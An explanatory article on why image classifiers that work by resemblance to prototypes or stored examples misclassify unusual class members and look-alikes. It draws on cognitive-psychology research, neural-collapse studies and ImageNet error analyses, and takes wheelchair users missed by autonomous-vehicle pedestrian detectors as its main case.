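# Why visual classifiers based on resemblance fail on unusual and look-alike objects

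## Classifying objects by resemblance to prototypes and examples

A resemblance-based classifier assigns an object to the class whose known members it looks most like. Psychologists developed the two standard rules for doing this to explain how people sort things into categories. One rule compares the object with the average of each class, and the other compares it with stored examples. Programmers use versions of both to classify images. The rules work well on objects that look like the rest of their class, but badly on members that look unusual and on objects outside the class that look like members. Automated driving has produced cases of both problems.

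DREDF's *Addressing disability and ableist bias in AVs*, a paper on autonomous vehicles from an American disability-rights group, describes a researcher who tested a driving model on images of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet and legs. The model did not recognise her as a person, and its output would have sent the vehicle through the intersection and into her. DREDF presents the case as anecdotal evidence and reports it second-hand.

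In the opposite case, a classifier accepts an object that only looks like a pedestrian. *Zeus* (2020), the winning team's description of its system for a student self-driving competition, reports that the competing car detected and tracked a child-sized dummy that stood in for a pedestrian at a crossing. The organisers wanted that response, but the same response to a shop mannequin on a public street would be a mistake. DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians*, which relays The Telegraph, reports that a driverless car once made an emergency stop because its software mistook life-sized pictures of film actors on the side of a bus for people in the road. The evidence for this is thin, as the speaker who told the story did not say when it happened, according to Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad*.

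The wheelchair user is an unusual member of the class "pedestrian" because she looks very different from a typical pedestrian. The mannequin is a look-alike, an object that resembles a typical pedestrian but isn't one. A vehicle that fails to recognize an unusual member may drive into someone. Mistaking a look-alike for a pedestrian usually makes the vehicle brake unnecessarily, which can also injure people. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, drawing on a TechCrunch investigation of September 2026, reports that sudden braking, often for phantom debris, was the most common cause of injury among people testing autonomous vehicles.

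### Feature space and distance

To compare images, a program must first describe each one with a set of numbers, called features. These numbers serve as coordinates in a feature space, where similar images lie close together. Skeptric's *Fashion MNIST with Prototype Methods*, a programming tutorial, uses the simplest version, in which the features are the pixels themselves. Its images are greyscale pictures of clothing, 28 pixels by 28, so each has 784 brightness values and occupies one point in a space of 784 dimensions. To measure the distance between two images, the program subtracts them pixel by pixel, squares the differences and averages the results.

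The accuracy of these comparisons depends on the features used. When images are compared pixel by pixel, shifting a picture of a shirt slightly to the left increases its distance from the original, although the shirt is the same. Vision networks learn features that are less affected by such changes. The last step of many networks closely resembles a comparison with one prototype per class.

### The prototype rule and the exemplar rule

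A prototype is one point that stands for a whole class, usually the average of its training examples in feature space. The prototype rule has two steps:

1. For each class, compute the mean of the training examples.
2. Give a new object the class whose mean is nearest.

Skeptric applied this rule to ten kinds of clothing, with 48,000 images for training and 12,000 held back for checking. It classified 68% of the held-back images correctly, where guessing would give about 10%. Sandals vary so much in shape that their mean is a grey blur, which was close to so many other images that the classifier chose "sandal" more often than any other label. Replacing the single sandal prototype with three raised accuracy only from 68.3% to 68.5%.

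The exemplar rule computes no average. An exemplar is a single stored example with which a new object is compared, and the rule adds up the new object's similarity to every exemplar of a class:

similarity = exp(−c × distance)

score of a class = sum of the similarities to all its exemplars

The classifier chooses the class with the largest score. Similarity is 1 when the distance is zero and falls towards 0 as the distance grows, at a rate set by the sensitivity, c. Suppose class A has one exemplar at distance 1 from the new object, and class B has five at distance 2. With c = 1, A scores 0.37 and B scores 0.68, so the classifier chooses B, the class with five moderately similar exemplars. With c = 3, A scores 0.050 and B scores 0.012, so it chooses A for its single close match. At very high c, the classifier copies the label of the nearest exemplar, while at c near zero, distance hardly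 matters and it chooses the class with the most exemplars.

Skeptric's second classifier, which takes a vote among the nearest stored images, is similar to the high-sensitivity version. It reached about 75% with only 1,000 stored images, and the tutorial's best nearest-neighbour classifier reached about 85%. Stored examples preserve the variety within a class, which averaging removes. However, they take up memory, and comparing each new image with all of them takes time.

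### Where the rules come from

Much of the earlier work in philosophy and psychology treated category membership as all-or-nothing, with an object belonging if it has certain defining features. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) tested an alternative from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. If each letter stands for an attribute, the members of a category may overlap in the pattern AB, BC, CD, DE, where each member shares an attribute with another but no attribute is common to all. Rosch and Mervis predicted that people would find an item typical in proportion to the attributes it shares with other members.

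Their first experiment used six categories, among them furniture, fruit and vehicles, with 20 items in each. Earlier participants had rated how well each item fitted their idea of the category. Among the vehicles, the car came first, the bicycle seventh, the wheelchair twelfth and the elevator last. The experimenters then gave 400 students six items each and a minute and a half per item to write down its attributes. They weighted each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, then added up the weights of each item's attributes. The rank correlation between this score and rated typicality was between 0.84 and 0.94 in all six categories. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two.

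The researchers also had other participants rate the similarity of every pair of items. When they mapped the items so that similar ones lay close together, the items with the highest scores fell near the centre. A later experiment with pictures of cars, chairs, lamps and other objects gave correlations from 0.69 to 0.94, so the pattern holds for pictures as well as words.

Typicality in this sense means how close a member lies to the centre of its class, which differs from how frequently people encounter it. *Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, points out that a person may see rugs and tables every day and still find tables far more typical as furniture.

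These correlations concern ratings, but Rosch and Mervis also counted the errors students made while learning to sort strings of letters into two invented categories. In one version, students made on average 2.4 errors on the strings that shared the most letters with the rest of their category and 9.5 on those that shared the fewest. In another experiment, students made 7.1 errors on strings that overlapped little with the other category and 12.6 on strings that overlapped a lot. Strings were therefore harder to sort when they resembled their own category less or the other category more. The students eventually learned every string, so the difficulty was temporary for people who received feedback.

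Rosch and Mervis described how categories are structured but left open how people sort objects into them. One popular answer was that people form an average of a category's examples. This was supported by the finding that people classify a category's central pattern almost as fast and accurately as the patterns they trained on, even when they have never seen it. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that stored examples alone could produce this effect. Nosofsky and Johansen later explained that the central pattern resembles many stored examples, whereas a training example may closely resemble only itself.

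In Medin and Schaffer's context model, each dimension on which two objects differ has a similarity between 0 and 1, and the overall similarity is the product of these values. If every differing dimension has similarity s, an object that differs from one exemplar in one dimension and from another in three has a total similarity of s + s³, while an object that differs from both in two dimensions has a total of 2s². The first total is larger by s(1 − s)², which is positive for any s between 0 and 1, so one close match counts for more than two middling ones. In four experiments with geometric forms and schematic faces, the model fitted people's answers better than rules that add up evidence dimension by dimension, including prototype rules.

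Medin and Schaffer used a mannequin to explain why they multiplied the similarities of individual features. A mannequin resembles a person in many ways, but nobody mistakes it for one, because a single difference, that it is not alive, can bring the product close to zero. This works only if the classifier has a feature that records the difference and gives it enough weight, and no pixel value records whether an object is alive.

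In the 1980s, Robert Nosofsky extended the context model from either-or attributes to continuous dimensions. The exponential formula comes from his version, the generalized context model. The two forms agree because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so a product of similarities across dimensions corresponds to a sum of distances. In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, Nosofsky also explored summed similarity as a measure of typicality. By this measure, an object is typical if it has many close neighbours in its class, and the calculation doesn't use an average. Nosofsky and Johansen add that sensitivity and the attention people pay to each dimension vary with context, so the same two objects can count as more or less similar in different tasks.

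### Classifiers, detectors and their scores

A classifier assigns a class to an image or a region cut from one. A detector also has to find the objects. Mannion (2019), in *Vulnerable road user detection*, divides detection into localisation, which determines where an object is, and classification. In one common design, a first stage proposes regions that may contain an object, and a second stage labels each region with a class or as background.

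Both rules, as stated, always choose some class, so they need an addition before they can dismiss an object. If an object's summed similarity is 0.002 to pedestrians and 0.0001 to cyclists, it resembles neither, yet pedestrians account for 95% of the total. The usual remedy is a threshold, a minimum similarity below which the classifier rejects the object as fitting none of its known classes. Rejection keeps litter bins out of the pedestrian class, but it can also exclude an unusual pedestrian, such as a woman travelling backwards in a wheelchair.

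Researchers score a detector by matching its reports with the objects that human annotators have marked. Suppose ten street images contain four pedestrians, and a detector makes five reports, each with a confidence value. Ranked from most to least confident, the reports are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The detector's scores depend on the lowest confidence the user accepts.

| Reports accepted | Pedestrians found | Miss rate | False positives per image | Precision |
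|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 4 | 75% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0.1 | 67% |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 25% | 0.1 | 75% |
| 5 | 3 of 4 | 25% | 0.2 | 60% |

The miss rate is the share of real pedestrians that the detector fails to report. A false positive is a reported object that is not there or does not belong to the reported class, and precision is the share of accepted reports that are correct. A user can always lower the miss rate by accepting weaker reports and more false positives, so a miss rate means little without the number of false positives per image. Average precision summarizes the whole list in one figure. In its basic form, it is the average, over all real pedestrians, of the precision at the point where the detector finds each one, with zero for any it never finds. Here the four values are 100%, 100%, 75% and 0%, which average 69%.

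Such totals can hide failures on a small group. If one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair, missing every wheelchair user adds only half a percentage point to a detector's miss rate. Most datasets cannot be used to measure this failure because they label only broad classes such as pedestrian and cyclist. *PMMA* (2026) presents one of the few exceptions, a Montreal dataset of more than 28,000 images with separate labels for people who use wheelchairs, walkers or canes.

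### Not seeing and not recognising

A detector can miss a pedestrian for reasons other than how closely the person resembles its examples. In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016) set detectors to average one false positive per ten images and sorted the errors by hand. Many of the 148 missed pedestrians were small or partly hidden. Darkness can also cause misses, because ordinary cameras perform much worse in low light, as Mannion notes. In all these conditions, the image contains too little information about the person, however typical they look.

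In an extreme case, on 23 January 2026 in Santa Monica, California, a young pedestrian stepped into the road from behind a tall SUV and was hit by a driverless Waymo car. Waymo reports in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its system detected the pedestrian as soon as they began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB, the US federal accident investigator, describes what appears to be the same crash, in which a student crossed quickly between stopped vehicles in daylight and clear weather. The claim of immediate detection comes only from Waymo, but neither account suggests that the pedestrian looked unusual, and a different classification rule would not have let the sensors see through the SUV.

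A system may miss a pedestrian because the person looks unusual or because the person is hard to see. Testing whether it would detect a typical pedestrian in the same place, in the same light and behind the same cover can distinguish these causes. If it would, the first person's appearance caused the failure. DREDF's wheelchair anecdote doesn't include this comparison, so the woman's unusual posture and motion probably caused the failure, but this hasn't been established.

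Some detectors locate an object correctly but mislabel it. *DROW* (2016) describes a laser-based detector that located wheelchairs and walking frames accurately but often labelled the walking frames as wheelchairs. Its developers suspected that the cause was the training set, which held far more wheelchairs. When each class is scored separately, each of these mistakes counts as a missed walking frame and a false wheelchair, just as if the detector had overlooked the frame and reported a wheelchair on an empty stretch of floor.

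## How far current vision networks classify by resemblance

Some vision networks are designed to compare each new image with prototypes or stored examples. Most instead turn the image into features and pass these through a final layer of weights. Under certain training conditions, this layer behaves like a comparison with class averages, but most datasets for training detectors do not meet those conditions.

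### Comparing an image with class averages

The simplest system that explicitly classifies by resemblance is a nearest-class-mean classifier, which applies the prototype rule to a network's features instead of to pixels. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, trained a network to use this rule so that it could learn new classes from a handful of examples, too few for ordinary retraining. The network converts the labelled examples and the new image into points in feature space and averages each class's examples to get the class's prototype. It gives each class a probability proportional to exp(−d²), where d is the distance from the new image to that prototype, so the class with the nearest prototype is the most probable.

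During training, the program repeatedly picks a random set of classes, builds prototypes from some of their images and uses these to classify other images from the same classes. It then adjusts the network to make the right answers more probable. As a result, images of the same class cluster around a single point in the feature space.

The network had to sort small colour photographs into five classes it had not trained on, so guessing would score 20%. It scored 49.4% with one labelled example per class and 68.2% with five. A nearest-neighbour classifier that used features from an ordinary network scored 28.9% and 49.8%. With one example per class, the average is that example, so the prototype rule and the nearest-neighbour rule are the same. The gain from 28.9% to 49.4% therefore came from the features and the distance measure, not from averaging.

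### Comparing parts of an image

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a network called ProtoPNet that compares parts of objects, so that people could follow its reasoning. They trained it on photographs of 200 bird species, with ten prototypes per species. It works as follows:

1. Its early layers turn the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, with a set of features at each position.
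2. For each of the 2,000 prototypes, it finds the grid position with the smallest squared distance, d².
3. It converts that distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. As in the exemplar rule, closer matches score higher.
4. For each species, it multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up.

In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head had a similarity score of 6.5 to a stored woodpecker head, and its wing had a score of 4.4 to a stored wing. Both scores contributed to the correct answer.

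ProtoPNet's training first moves each prototype close to parts of its own species and away from parts of others, then replaces it with the nearest patch from a training image of the same species. The network therefore stores pieces of individual examples rather than averages, which makes it closer to the exemplar rule. Its accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 points above that of six ordinary networks with the same early layers. Comparing parts can thus replace the usual final layer with little loss of accuracy, but this does not show that the ordinary networks were already making such comparisons.

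A later system, PIP-Net, still looks for familiar parts but no longer stores points or measures the distance to any example. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues explain in *PIP-Net* that the network estimates how likely each patch of an image is to show each of several hundred learned parts. It keeps the highest value for each part as a presence score between 0 and 1. To score a class, it multiplies each presence score by a non-negative weight and adds the results.

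PIP-Net can reject an image with no familiar parts because such an image scores near zero for every class. Nauta and colleagues trained one version on 37 breeds of cat and dog and set its thresholds to accept 95% of pet photographs. At those thresholds, the network also accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs, perhaps because birds share more parts with pets than cars do. On a broader set of 158 classes, PIP-Net reached 85% accuracy, compared with 91% for an ordinary network, although its developers had not tuned it for that set.

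### The nearest mean as a linear classifier

Most image classifiers end in a linear classifier. For each class, it multiplies every feature by a weight, adds the results and adds a fixed offset. The class with the highest score wins. Snell and colleagues show that choosing the nearest mean is a special case of this. If x is the image's point and μ is the mean of a class, the squared distance between them expands to

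‖x − μ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2μ·x + ‖μ‖²

Here μ·x is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖x‖² is the squared length of x. Because ‖x‖² is the same for every class, it cannot affect which mean is nearest. The nearest mean therefore belongs to the class with the highest value of

score = 2μ·x − ‖μ‖²

This is a linear classifier with weights 2μ and offset −‖μ‖².

Suppose class A has its mean at (1, 2), class B has its mean at (4, 0), and a new image lies at (2, 2). The image's squared distance is 1 to A's mean and 8 to B's. Its scores are 7 for A and 0 for B, so A wins by 7 in both calculations.

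The discarded term matters when a classifier has to reject objects. An image at (−20, 40) is far from both means, with squared distances of 1,885 and 2,176, yet its score for A is 115, much higher than the nearby image's score. A threshold on the linear score would therefore accept this image by a wider margin than a typical member of A, although a threshold on distance would reject it.

The converse is weaker. If a class has weights w and offset b, choosing the highest linear score is the same as choosing the smallest value of

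‖x − w/2‖² − (b + ‖w‖²/4)

Every linear classifier can thus be treated as measuring the distance to one point per class, w/2, and subtracting a fixed bonus for that class. However, the algebra doesn't require that point to be the class average or to lie near any real image. Doubling all the weights and offsets moves the points twice as far from the origin without changing any decision. A linear final layer is therefore no evidence that a network compares objects with typical members of a class. To find out whether it does, researchers have to measure where the class means lie and whether the weights line up with them.

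### Neural collapse in ordinary classifiers

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) made these measurements on networks with no built-in prototypes in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained 480 models from three widely used families, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, on seven image collections ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet, a large set of photographs. Every class had the same, or very nearly the same, number of training images. They trained each model for 300 or 350 epochs (passes through the training set), continuing long after it could classify almost every training image correctly.

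In this late phase of training, the features of training images from the same class gathered around their mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and spread as far apart as possible, so that three means would form an equilateral triangle and four a regular tetrahedron. The weights for each class came to point in the same direction as its mean. The network increasingly chose the class whose mean was nearest to the image's features. Papyan and colleagues call these four changes neural collapse.

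The last change follows from the others. When all the means have the same length, the offset −‖μ‖² is the same for every class and does not affect the choice, so weights proportional to the means are enough to select the nearest mean. The researchers also measured how often a network's answer differed from the class with the nearest training mean on images it had not trained on, and this share tended towards zero as training went on.

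Long training matters because a network's loss can keep falling after the network stops making errors on its training images. The loss also depends on how much probability the network gives to the right answer. Further training raises this probability and continues to tighten the features around their class means. Many large models stop training much earlier. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) point out in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that models trained on huge collections from the internet often complete less than one pass through the data. The features of these models do not collapse to the class means on the training images, yet the models can perform as well as those whose features do.

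Hui and colleagues also found that the features of training images collapsed but those of test images did not. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a new image can land far from its class mean and still be closer to that mean than to any other. The difference matters for unusual members of a class, because the classifier usually hasn't been trained on them. We can't tell from a tight cluster of training pedestrians where the woman travelling backwards in her wheelchair would fall. We can't tell from near-perfect agreement with the nearest-mean rule across a whole test set either, because the few disagreements could be concentrated among unusual images.

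Even on training images, the collapse was far from complete for ImageNet, the hardest task. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) gives the ratio of variation within classes to variation between classes in the original experiments. It was about 0.0001 for handwritten digits but more than 1 for ImageNet, even though the researchers had used only 600 photographs per class. Classes therefore form single tight clusters much more clearly for simple images than for varied photographs.

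### Unequal classes and detectors

Street scenes rarely contain equal numbers of each kind of object. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) examines theoretically how this imbalance affects a network's final layer. It simplifies the problem by assuming that training can directly set the features entering this layer, within limits. If every class has the same number of examples, the best solution is the evenly spaced arrangement that Papyan and colleagues observed. The model predicts minority collapse when the numbers are unequal, and later experiments confirmed this effect.

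*Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) summarises the result for datasets whose classes come in two sizes. Once the ratio between the sizes passes a threshold, the small classes all end up with the same weights. They then receive the same score for every image, except for any fixed offset, so the final layer cannot tell them apart. If wheelchair users and people with walking frames were two such classes in a street dataset, the network would lose the distinction between them.

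In less extreme cases, the features of each class still cluster around their mean, but the lengths and directions of the class means and weights depend on how many examples each class has. Without the equal lengths that made the linear classifier match the nearest-mean rule, the network may favour one class even when the image's features lie nearer to the mean of another.

The case for applying neural collapse to detectors is weaker than the case for applying it to classifiers of whole images. The complete four-part pattern requires balanced data, although features still gather around class centres when some classes have more examples than others. *Hierarchical Neural Collapse Detection Transformer for Class Incremental Object Detection* (2025), which brings the theory to object detection, states that most detection datasets are not balanced, but it goes too far in saying that collapse occurs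 only with balanced data. Detectors also have to separate objects from background, which usually fills most of the regions they examine. Papyan and colleagues and Hui and colleagues measured only classifiers of whole images, so the claim that a pedestrian detector chooses the nearest class mean is an inference that still needs testing.

### Class names as prototypes

Image-text models such as OpenAI's CLIP learn from captioned pictures to map images and text to points in the same feature space. To classify an image, a user supplies the names of the possible classes, and the model chooses the name whose point is closest to the image's. These models usually scale every point to length 1, so the squared distance between an image x and a name t is 2 − 2x·t, and the name with the largest x·t is the nearest.

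This method explicitly classifies by resemblance to one point per class, but each point comes from words instead of an average of examples. Snell and colleagues tested an earlier form of the idea on bird photographs. They trained a second network to turn a description of each species into a prototype, so the system could recognise species without labelled photographs of them.

The position of such a prototype depends on how the training captions pair words with pictures. If caption writers rarely use "pedestrian" for someone in a wheelchair, an image of a wheelchair user may lie far from the "pedestrian" prototype, even if it lies close to the prototype for "person in a wheelchair".

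### Similarity to a network and similarity to people

The networks measure all these distances in feature spaces they have learned, where images that are close together may not look alike to people. Nauta and colleagues give the example of cartoon pictures sorted into two classes, one for pictures that contain a sun or a dog and one for pictures that contain neither. A network trained only on the class labels may use one prototype for both the sun and the dog, because pictures of either belong to the same class. In the same way, a network trained on many labelled wheelchair users could learn to place them near people on foot in its feature space. Someone who looks unusual to a human observer may therefore still be close to the class centre.

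Learned similarity can also separate images that people can barely tell apart. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) trained ProtoPNets on the same 200 bird species after applying strong JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, to the images of 100 randomly chosen species. The networks classified 80% to 82% of test images correctly when the images of those 100 species were also compressed, but only 45% to 50% when no test images were. The similarity between bird parts and their best-matching prototypes also dropped sharply, although the birds looked almost the same to people.

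Only half the species had changed between the two tests, so accuracy on those species fell further than overall accuracy. If accuracy was initially the same on both halves, it fell from about 80% to between 9% and 18% on the changed half. The networks had evidently learned to identify species by traces of compression, a clue that worked on the training images but was useless for identifying birds. When the researchers compressed images at random during training, the networks scored 75% to 77% on the compressed test and 76% to 78% on the original. The experiment shows that accidental patterns in the training data can shape a network's measure of similarity, but not that JPEG compression always disrupts it.

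A second experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues produced the opposite mismatch, in which two parts that look nothing alike match closely in feature space. They took photographs that a ProtoPNet had classified correctly and added noise, too faint for people to notice, that was calculated to make a part of the bird, such as its belly, match a prototype of something else, such as a head. On 200 test photographs, the noise moved at least one of the five best-matching prototypes to the wrong place in 99.5% of cases for one network and 93% for another. Training on deliberately altered images reduced these rates to 34% and 27%, but also lowered accuracy on normal photographs by about 20 percentage points. Ordinary street images do not contain noise designed for this purpose, so these rates are weak evidence of how often such errors would occur in traffic.

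The pictures that ProtoPNet displays as explanations can also mislead. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2024) reports how much of an image can influence the features at a single grid position. In most networks of this type, the whole image can influence them, and the lowest average reported is about 70% of the image. When such a network displays a matching bird's head, the similarity may therefore also depend on the body or the background.

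A change of view can also alter which prototypes a familiar object most resembles. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) cropped a photograph of a western grebe, a water bird, to show only its head. Two of its three closest prototypes then belonged to other species. When they rotated the photograph by 25 degrees, one of the three closest was a patch of background from another species. This is a single example, but the bird was an ordinary member of its species and only the view had changed.

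### Which systems the criticism covers

Nearest-class-mean classifiers, prototypical networks, ProtoPNet and image-text models literally classify by resemblance, because each computes a similarity to a prototype or stored part. PIP-Net does so only in a looser sense, by detecting familiar parts. Ordinary image classifiers do not store class means or measure distances to them, but the nearest-mean rule still predicts most of their decisions when classes are balanced and training is long. It is plausible but unproven that the same holds for pedestrian detectors.

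The comparison between human typicality and all of these systems is only an analogy. Rosch and Mervis used attributes that people had listed, whereas a network's class centre depends on its training images and the features that helped it separate the labels, which may include traces of file compression. To show that a detector missed a wheelchair user because she was atypical, researchers would have to measure how far her image lay from those of other pedestrians in that detector's feature space.

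## Why unusual members of a class are rejected

An unusual member of a class looks very different from a typical one. A classifier may assign it to another class that it resembles more, or reject it because it does not resemble any class closely enough. If a vehicle's classifier made either error with a wheelchair user, that person would be missing from the vehicle's list of pedestrians.

An object far from the centre of its class may still be classified correctly. For example, "pedestrian" may still be the nearest class to a wheelchair user if nothing else in the training data resembles her. The outcome depends on which other examples lie near her and how the classifier combines them.

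### Unusual, rare, hard to see or out of distribution

An object is unusual if it looks different from typical members of its class, and rare if the training data contain few like it. A police officer on foot may be rare in a street dataset but has much the same outline as other walking adults. People sitting at bus stops are common but look different from people walking. A person in the dark is hard to see, which is a separate property from being unusual or rare. An out-of-distribution object is unlike anything in the training data, whether or not it belongs to a known class.

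The table applies these terms to a dataset that consists mostly of walking adults and contains no one crawling.

| Person in the road | Looks unusual | Rare in training | Hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer walking by day | No | Yes | No |
| Person sitting at a bus stop by day | Yes | No | No |
| Wheelchair user by day | Yes | Yes | No |
| Person crawling by day | Yes | Absent | No |
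| Walking adult in the dark | No | No | Yes |
| Wheelchair user in the dark | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The crawling person and a sofa that has fallen off a lorry are both out of distribution. A classifier should reject the sofa because it fits no known class, but it should recognise the crawling person as a pedestrian. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) make the same distinction between objects from unknown classes and familiar objects in unfamiliar positions in *Strike (with) a Pose*. A similarity threshold cannot separate the two cases if both objects are equally unlike everything in the training data.

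Some researchers use "atypical" more broadly. Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Perspective*, had people annotate 10,000 images and sorted their reasons for calling an image atypical into 20 kinds, covering unusual content, hidden objects, poor image quality and odd camera positions. Unusual content formed the largest group, but this definition also counts an image of an ordinary pedestrian half hidden by an SUV as atypical.

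### An example with two features

Suppose a program gives every object two scores from 0 to 10, one for the height of its outline and one for how much of the outline looks like human limbs. The training data contain 200 objects. To keep the arithmetic simple, objects of the same kind have the same scores.

| Training objects | Number | Height | Limbs | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking adults | 97 | 8 | 8 | Pedestrian |
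| Wheelchair users | 3 | 4 | 2 | Pedestrian |
| Bins, bollards and other street objects | 100 | 4 | 0 | Other |

The pedestrian prototype is the average of the first two rows:

height = (97 × 8 + 3 × 4) / 100 = 7.88

limbs = (97 × 8 + 3 × 2) / 100 = 7.82

A new wheelchair user appears at (4, 2). She is √(3.88² + 5.82²), or 7.0, from the pedestrian prototype and 2.0 from the prototype of the other street objects. The prototype rule therefore classifies her as a street object, even though the training data contain three correctly labeled people with exactly the same scores.

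The exemplar rule compares her with all 200 stored objects and adds up the similarities, exp(−c × distance). At a sensitivity of c = 1, the three wheelchair users contribute 1 each and the 97 walking adults only 0.07 between them, so the pedestrian class scores 3.07. Each street object contributes just 0.135, but there are 100 of them, and together they score 13.53. The probability of "pedestrian" is its share of the total:

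3.07 / (3.07 + 13.53) = 0.18

At c = 3, similarity falls off faster. The street objects now contribute 0.0025 each, or 0.25 in total, while the three identical wheelchair users still contribute a total of 3. The probability of "pedestrian" rises to 0.92, and the classifier labels her correctly.

A person crawling across the road has scores of (1, 3), unlike any stored example. The prototype rule classifies this person as a street object because the scores are 4.2 from the street-object prototype and 8.4 from the pedestrian prototype. At c = 3, the exemplar rule gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.43, but the person barely resembles either class, with similarity totals of 0.00023 for pedestrians and 0.00030 for street objects. The wheelchair user's similarity to pedestrians was about 13,000 times as large.

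Raising the sensitivity to 4 increases the crawling person's probability of being classed as a pedestrian to 0.69, but cuts their similarity to pedestrians to about 0.00001. The classifier would then choose the right class only because the wheelchair users happen to lie slightly closer to the crawling person than the bins do, and any realistic threshold would reject the person. At c = 3, lowering the threshold enough to accept the crawling person would also admit anything within 4.3 units of the walking adults, as long as no other class scored higher.

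### Averaging, outnumbering and missing examples

The prototype rule misclassifies the wheelchair user because it averages two clusters of pedestrians, and the mean describes only the larger one. Adding wheelchair users to the training data would not easily solve this. With 50 walking adults and 50 wheelchair users, the prototype would move to (6, 5), but it would still be 3.6 units from a wheelchair user, farther away than the street objects are. The rule would start to recognise wheelchair users only when they made up 73 of the 100 pedestrians.

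Exemplars fix this problem because they keep the clusters separate. Adding a second pedestrian prototype at (4, 2) would also fix it. Extra prototypes help only if they match the clusters that cause the errors, which may be why three sandal prototypes barely improved the clothing classifier described earlier.

At a sensitivity of c = 1, the exemplar rule errs because 100 moderately similar street objects outweigh three perfect matches. The prototype rule avoids this particular problem because each class has one mean, however many examples it contains. The exemplar rule avoids the error only if the sensitivity is high enough or the group has enough stored examples. Here, a sensitivity above about 1.75 would be enough, as would 14 stored wheelchair users at c = 1.

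High sensitivity also makes the classifier more vulnerable to labelling mistakes. If an annotator has labelled a lone wheelchair user as a street object, the classifier will give the same label to anyone who closely resembles her. At lower sensitivity, correctly labelled neighbours could outweigh the mistake.

The failure on the crawling person comes from missing examples, so the exemplar rule cannot correct it until someone collects a picture of a person crawling. A single stored example at (1, 3) would raise that person's probability to almost 1 at c = 3, but it would do little for someone lying flat or being carried if their scores were also far from every stored example.

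Ordinary networks can avoid some of these errors. In this example, the rule "pedestrian if the limb score is above 1" classifies all 200 training objects correctly and also accepts the crawling person, though it would accept a mannequin too. A linear final layer can learn this rule because training adjusts its weights to reduce errors instead of setting them from class averages. The features contain enough information to recognise the wheelchair user, but the prototype rule does not use it. The closer a network is to choosing the nearest class mean, the more it depends on its earlier layers to move unusual members towards the rest of their class.

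### Unusual objects among ImageNet errors

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, looked at how often errors of this kind occur in general photographs. A panel of five reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that ViT-3B, a large image classifier, made on 20,000 test images from ImageNet. After discussing disagreements and voting, they judged that 298 of the answers were correct or unclear, or that the original label was wrong, which left 378 mistakes.

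The panel sorted these mistakes into four categories:

| Kind of mistake | Share |
|---|---|
| Confusing two similar classes, such as dog breeds | 64.0% |
| Giving an object with no ImageNet class the name of a similar class | 14.3% |
| Naming something suggested by the surroundings or other misleading cues | 13.8% |
| Failing on a non-prototypical member of a class | 7.9% |

The non-prototypical category covers objects that look unusual for their class and resemble the class the network chose. For example, one network labelled an unusual whistle as perfume. The wheelchair user in the two-feature example also fits this category, because her features are far from those of most pedestrians and close to those of the street objects. A second network, Greedy Soups, made 249 mistakes, of which 7.6% fell into this category.

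These percentages are shares of the mistakes, so they do not give the error rate on unusual objects. ViT-3B's 30 non-prototypical mistakes are only 0.15% of the test images, but the panel did not count the unusual objects that the network classified correctly. The network failed on half of the unusual objects if the test set contained 60 of them, and on 1% if it contained 3,000.

*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to 962 networks. The number of mistakes was related to a network's overall accuracy for every other kind of error, but had no strong correlation with it for non-prototypical images. These images are therefore not inherently hard for all networks. An image far from its class centre in one network's feature space may be close to it in another's.

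How the images were chosen may also explain part of this result. Peychev and colleagues reused the panel's list, which contains only images that ViT-3B or Greedy Soups, two very accurate networks, got wrong. This selection makes similarly accurate networks look worse on this set and leaves out unusual objects that only weaker networks miss.

The category of non-prototypical objects is also uncertain. Peychev and colleagues call its definition "to a large extent subjective". Their automatic system put only 12 of the panel's 30 cases in this category. It attributed 13 of the others to confusion between similar classes, because it assigns each case the least serious explanation that fits.

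Errors in ImageNet's labels add to the uncertainty. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images showed objects from more than one class. A classifier's apparent mistake on an unusual object may therefore be a correct answer that the annotators missed.

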